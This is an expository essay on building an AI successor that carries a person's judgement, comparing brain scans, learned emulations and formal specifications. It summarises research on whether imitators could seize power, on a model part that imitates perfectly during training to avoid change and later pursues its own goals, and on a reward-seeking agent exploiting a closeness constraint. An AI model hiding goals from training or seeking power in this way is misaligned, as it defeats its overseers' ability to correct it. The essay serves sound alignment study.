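A learned emulation is trained on a record of many situations the bookseller has faced and what she did in each, so it doesn't require slicing her brain. For every situation, a model assigns a probability to each thing she might do. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of what she actually did. After enough adjustments, the model can act in her place by choosing each action with the probability it assigns to her taking it.

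Yudkowsky warns that a model like this may have to be smarter than the person, and compares it to an alien actress playing a human. Suppose the bookseller writes a customer a twenty-word note, and each word had about a one-in-two chance of following the words before it. The probability of that exact note was 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. One run of a perfect simulation of her would produce some note, but training the model requires the probability of the note she actually wrote. Someone who could only run the simulation would need about a million runs to see that note once.

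Even when a model predicts a person's writing one word at a time, it has to infer from the earlier words what she was probably thinking. She doesn't have to infer her own thoughts, so a model that does this well has a skill she lacks. It may have acquired that skill by becoming a capable general reasoner that imitates her, and nobody could be sure how such a reasoner would behave in situations unlike those it was trained on.

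In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth accepts this argument, though he isn't sure that the actress would have any aims beyond predicting. The exception is when known facts completely determine a person's next action. One run of a simulation then shows what the person will do, so predicting them is no harder than being them. Wyeth's proposed solution is therefore to give the model recordings of the person's brain, which should leave much less to guess.

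Current recordings would make the task too easy, because the model could read a decision she had already made directly from them. So Wyeth would make the recordings progressively older during training. The model might first get a recording from a tenth of a second before she speaks, then a second before, then a minute. To predict her from an old recording, it has to work out how her thinking would continue. He would also train the model from scratch, so that it probably wouldn't start out much smarter than she is if the precautions failed.

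The plan has a weak point near the end, because a recording from an hour ago is consistent with many possible notes, which brings back the uncertainty that favoured the actress. Wyeth has to hope that by then the model has settled into simulating the bookseller and that further training won't push it towards something cleverer. He thinks there may be a stable region around perfect prediction where this happens, but he hasn't shown that it exists.

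It also needs data that nobody can collect. Researchers can record about a million neurons in a mouse 20 times a second. Recording all of the bookseller's neurons 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion measurements a second, about 860,000 times as many as in the mouse. In people, researchers can record single neurons only in tiny regions, and only in patients. Wyeth's plan may need far less than a complete recording, but nobody knows how much would be enough.

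### Would an imitator be safe?

Wyeth cites Cohen and Hutter (2025), who are more optimistic than he is about imitation learning. They argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. A program that did both would be a terrible imitation of any human, and a highly advanced imitator should be a good one, so anyone who predicts otherwise has to justify every step.

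Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments, three of which describe a part of the program that develops its own aims. In one, the imitator has to decide what to think about, and the part that decides tries to take over the world to get more resources for predicting. They reply that this part has only ever affected a calculation inside a computer, so the simplest theory it could form is that its choices affect nothing else. It would then have no reason to try to influence the outside world.

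An imitator of people has to reproduce human planning, which is a bit lazy. This is one reply to another argument, that such an imitator must contain a planner, because people plan, and that a planner will discover the advantages of seizing power. A second reply is that the imitator uses plans only to make predictions. If it works out how the bookseller would order stock, nothing inside the program carries out the resulting plan.

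The third argument concerns deception. A part of the model with its own goals might imitate her perfectly during training to avoid being changed, then pursue those goals later. Cohen and Hutter answer that training gives it no reason to expect a time after training. Its only useful contribution would be approving the work of another part that does the imitating, and they consider this approval trivial. Training should therefore remove it or repurpose it. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

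The other three arguments claim that the imitator could misunderstand what it is imitating:

- It might conclude that its data come from distant beings who are simulating the bookseller for their own purposes, the danger already raised for Christiano's definition. Cohen and Hutter think a theory without the beings would always be simpler.
- It might learn "win the auction" instead of "bid as she would", because winning is a simpler idea. They reply that a program clever enough to take over the world could tell her bidding from perfect bidding.
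- It might decide that it is a character in a story about an AI that conquers the world. They answer that a human author doesn't know how to conquer the world, so an imitation of one wouldn't either.

These replies make a takeover by a *good* imitator look unlikely. They reassure the bookseller less, because an imitator could pose no threat to humanity and still sell her mother's book. The argument is also weakest where a successor would most need it, in handling power she never had. She has never controlled a street or a pension fund, so we can't tell from her records how she would behave if she did.

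Wyeth notes that Cohen and his co-authors were more pessimistic about generalization in a follow-up paper. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), by Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, contains one such result. They consider an agent that seeks reward but has to stay close to an imitator of someone trustworthy. In a completely new situation, a careful imitator can't rule out that the person would follow some simple rule, such as never speaking again. Suppose it gives that rule a probability of one in a thousand. The agent can then follow the rule for ever and, by the usual measure of closeness, differ from the imitator by only about 10 bits in total. The imitator alone would rarely follow the rule, but an agent searching for ways to get more reward will find it.

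### Language models that play particular people

Prompting a language model to act as someone is much cheaper than any of this. To test how well it works, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They gave a language model each transcript and had it answer a long social survey as that person. The model matched about 69% of people's answers. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own answers, so the model's score was 85% (69 divided by 81). Given only facts such as age, sex and race, it scored 71%. It did less well on economic games played for money than on the survey.

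In a harder test in 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" from people's detailed answers to earlier questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but so were those of models given only demographic facts. The correlation between a person's answers and her twin's was only about 0.2, although the detailed information improved it.

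High accuracy and low correlation can easily go together. If three-quarters of a town want a new library, a model that answers "yes" for everyone is right 75% of the time but can't identify who disagrees, which a successor must be able to do. A correlation of 0.2 means the twin's answers account for about 4% of the variation between people.

Language models have improved since these tests, and longer records may help. A commenter on Wyeth's essay is building approximate copies of people from very long prompts and calls the results surprisingly good, but gives no figures there. Even a perfect survey score would mostly show that a model can predict which of a few fixed answers the bookseller would choose for ordinary questions. Many other people have answered similar questions, so the model can draw on their answers. It has fewer to draw on when a successor must decide whether a shop with only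 software customers is still a shop. Her answers would be useful evidence about her values, but no one has scored a model on a situation that neither she nor anyone like her has faced.

### How much of a specification exists?

Some parts of a formal specification, such as utility theory and Dai's decision theory, already exist as precise mathematics. Dai's theory needs a source of probabilities for unproved mathematical claims. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described a program that produces such probabilities and improves them over time, but it is far too slow for practical use.

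Programmers have run the methods for inferring preferences, mostly on small problems. In the most ambitious recent case, *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues created an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft without being told which house they want. It reduced the number of actions people needed, even though there were more than 10^400 possible goals. This is progress on helping someone whose wishes are uncertain. But every goal is an arrangement of blocks, so the researchers could specify in advance what a person might want, which the bookseller's builders can't do.

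Of the definitions that point to a person, Christiano's is fully specified, Leake and Persson have written out most of theirs, and Ku's is in computer code. Nobody can compute any of them, so nobody has checked whether they pick out a person's judgement. Researchers might be able to run a small test by building a simulated world that contains a simple program in place of the bookseller, and seeing whether a cut-down definition finds that program's answer. Success would show that the cut-down definition works in a world whose physics the researchers wrote themselves.

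The least developed part is the rule for translating her preferences when her picture of the world changes, as when she learns that there are no souls. This rule has no accepted mathematical version. Few people work on these questions full time. MIRI, which published much of the early work, turned mainly to policy and public communication in 2024. Kosoy and Demski have continued to work on the theory of agents, and Skalse and Abate on the limits of inferring rewards.

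### Choosing between unfinished plans

| | Scanned brain | Learned emulation | Formal specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| To solve first | Which biological details matter, and how to measure them | How to keep a model like her in new situations | How to define her values exactly, and how to make an AI pursue the definition |
| How to check it | Compare its neural activity and decisions with records from her life | Compare its decisions with hers on cases left out of training | Prove facts about the definition and try small versions |
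| Cost in capability | Large, because it thinks with a human brain's methods | Large, for the same reason | Possibly small, but no one knows how to build the agent |
| Likely partial failure | A confused or altered person | A good likeness that fails when something new happens | A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal, or one that can't work out what its goal implies |

One test would work for all three. Before the handover, the bookseller could decide a hundred difficult cases and seal her answers, and the successor could then decide the same cases. If all hundred matched, she could be about 95% confident that it disagrees with her on no more than 3% of cases like these. A successor that makes a thousand such decisions a day could still get 30 of them wrong. The test also can include only cases she has thought of.

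An emulation allows checks that a bare formula doesn't. The person's friends could talk to the emulation for months and ask what it remembers. Researchers could first practise on animals, for example by teaching a worm where to find food, scanning it, and checking whether the copy remembers. For davidad's programme, the participants suggested recording a small clump of living human brain tissue, slicing it, and checking whether a model built from the slices reproduces the recording. This would test the scanning method, but not whether an emulation decides as the person would, because a clump of tissue doesn't make decisions.

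A reader of the fly critique asked whether abilities or alignment would fail first in an imperfect human upload. It would be safer for the abilities to fail first, since the upload's makers would notice a successor that couldn't add. Another commenter gave a reason to worry about subtler faults. Random errors in billions of neurons may cancel out, but a tiny dose of LSD alters the whole mind by changing signals throughout the brain in a similar way. The reply was that the drug's effects already show up in small samples of neurons, so researchers could catch a fault of that size early.

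A medical case suggests that brain damage can change a person's character while leaving their intelligence intact. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man who had lost part of his frontal lobes in an operation for a tumour. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he went bankrupt in a reckless business venture, lost several jobs and divorced twice. An emulation with a similar fault might pass every test of ability and still ruin the bookseller's business. A specification with one missing value could do more harm, because it could direct an agent much more capable than an emulation with human-level competence.

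That lack of capability is also emulation's main commercial weakness. Wyeth thinks people would trust emulations of themselves more than a chatbot, and might accept an emulation that needed, say, ten times as much hardware. But he guesses that the gap would keep growing. Schons took up the subject because he hoped emulation would make AI safer, but he is less sure of this now that AI is developing so fast.

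An imperfect emulation might be useful before anyone could trust it as a successor. Wyeth suggests running one for only twenty seconds at a time, to predict whether the person it copies is about to take a step in her reasoning that she will soon regret. The bookseller could use such an emulation while deciding about the museum and still make the decision herself.
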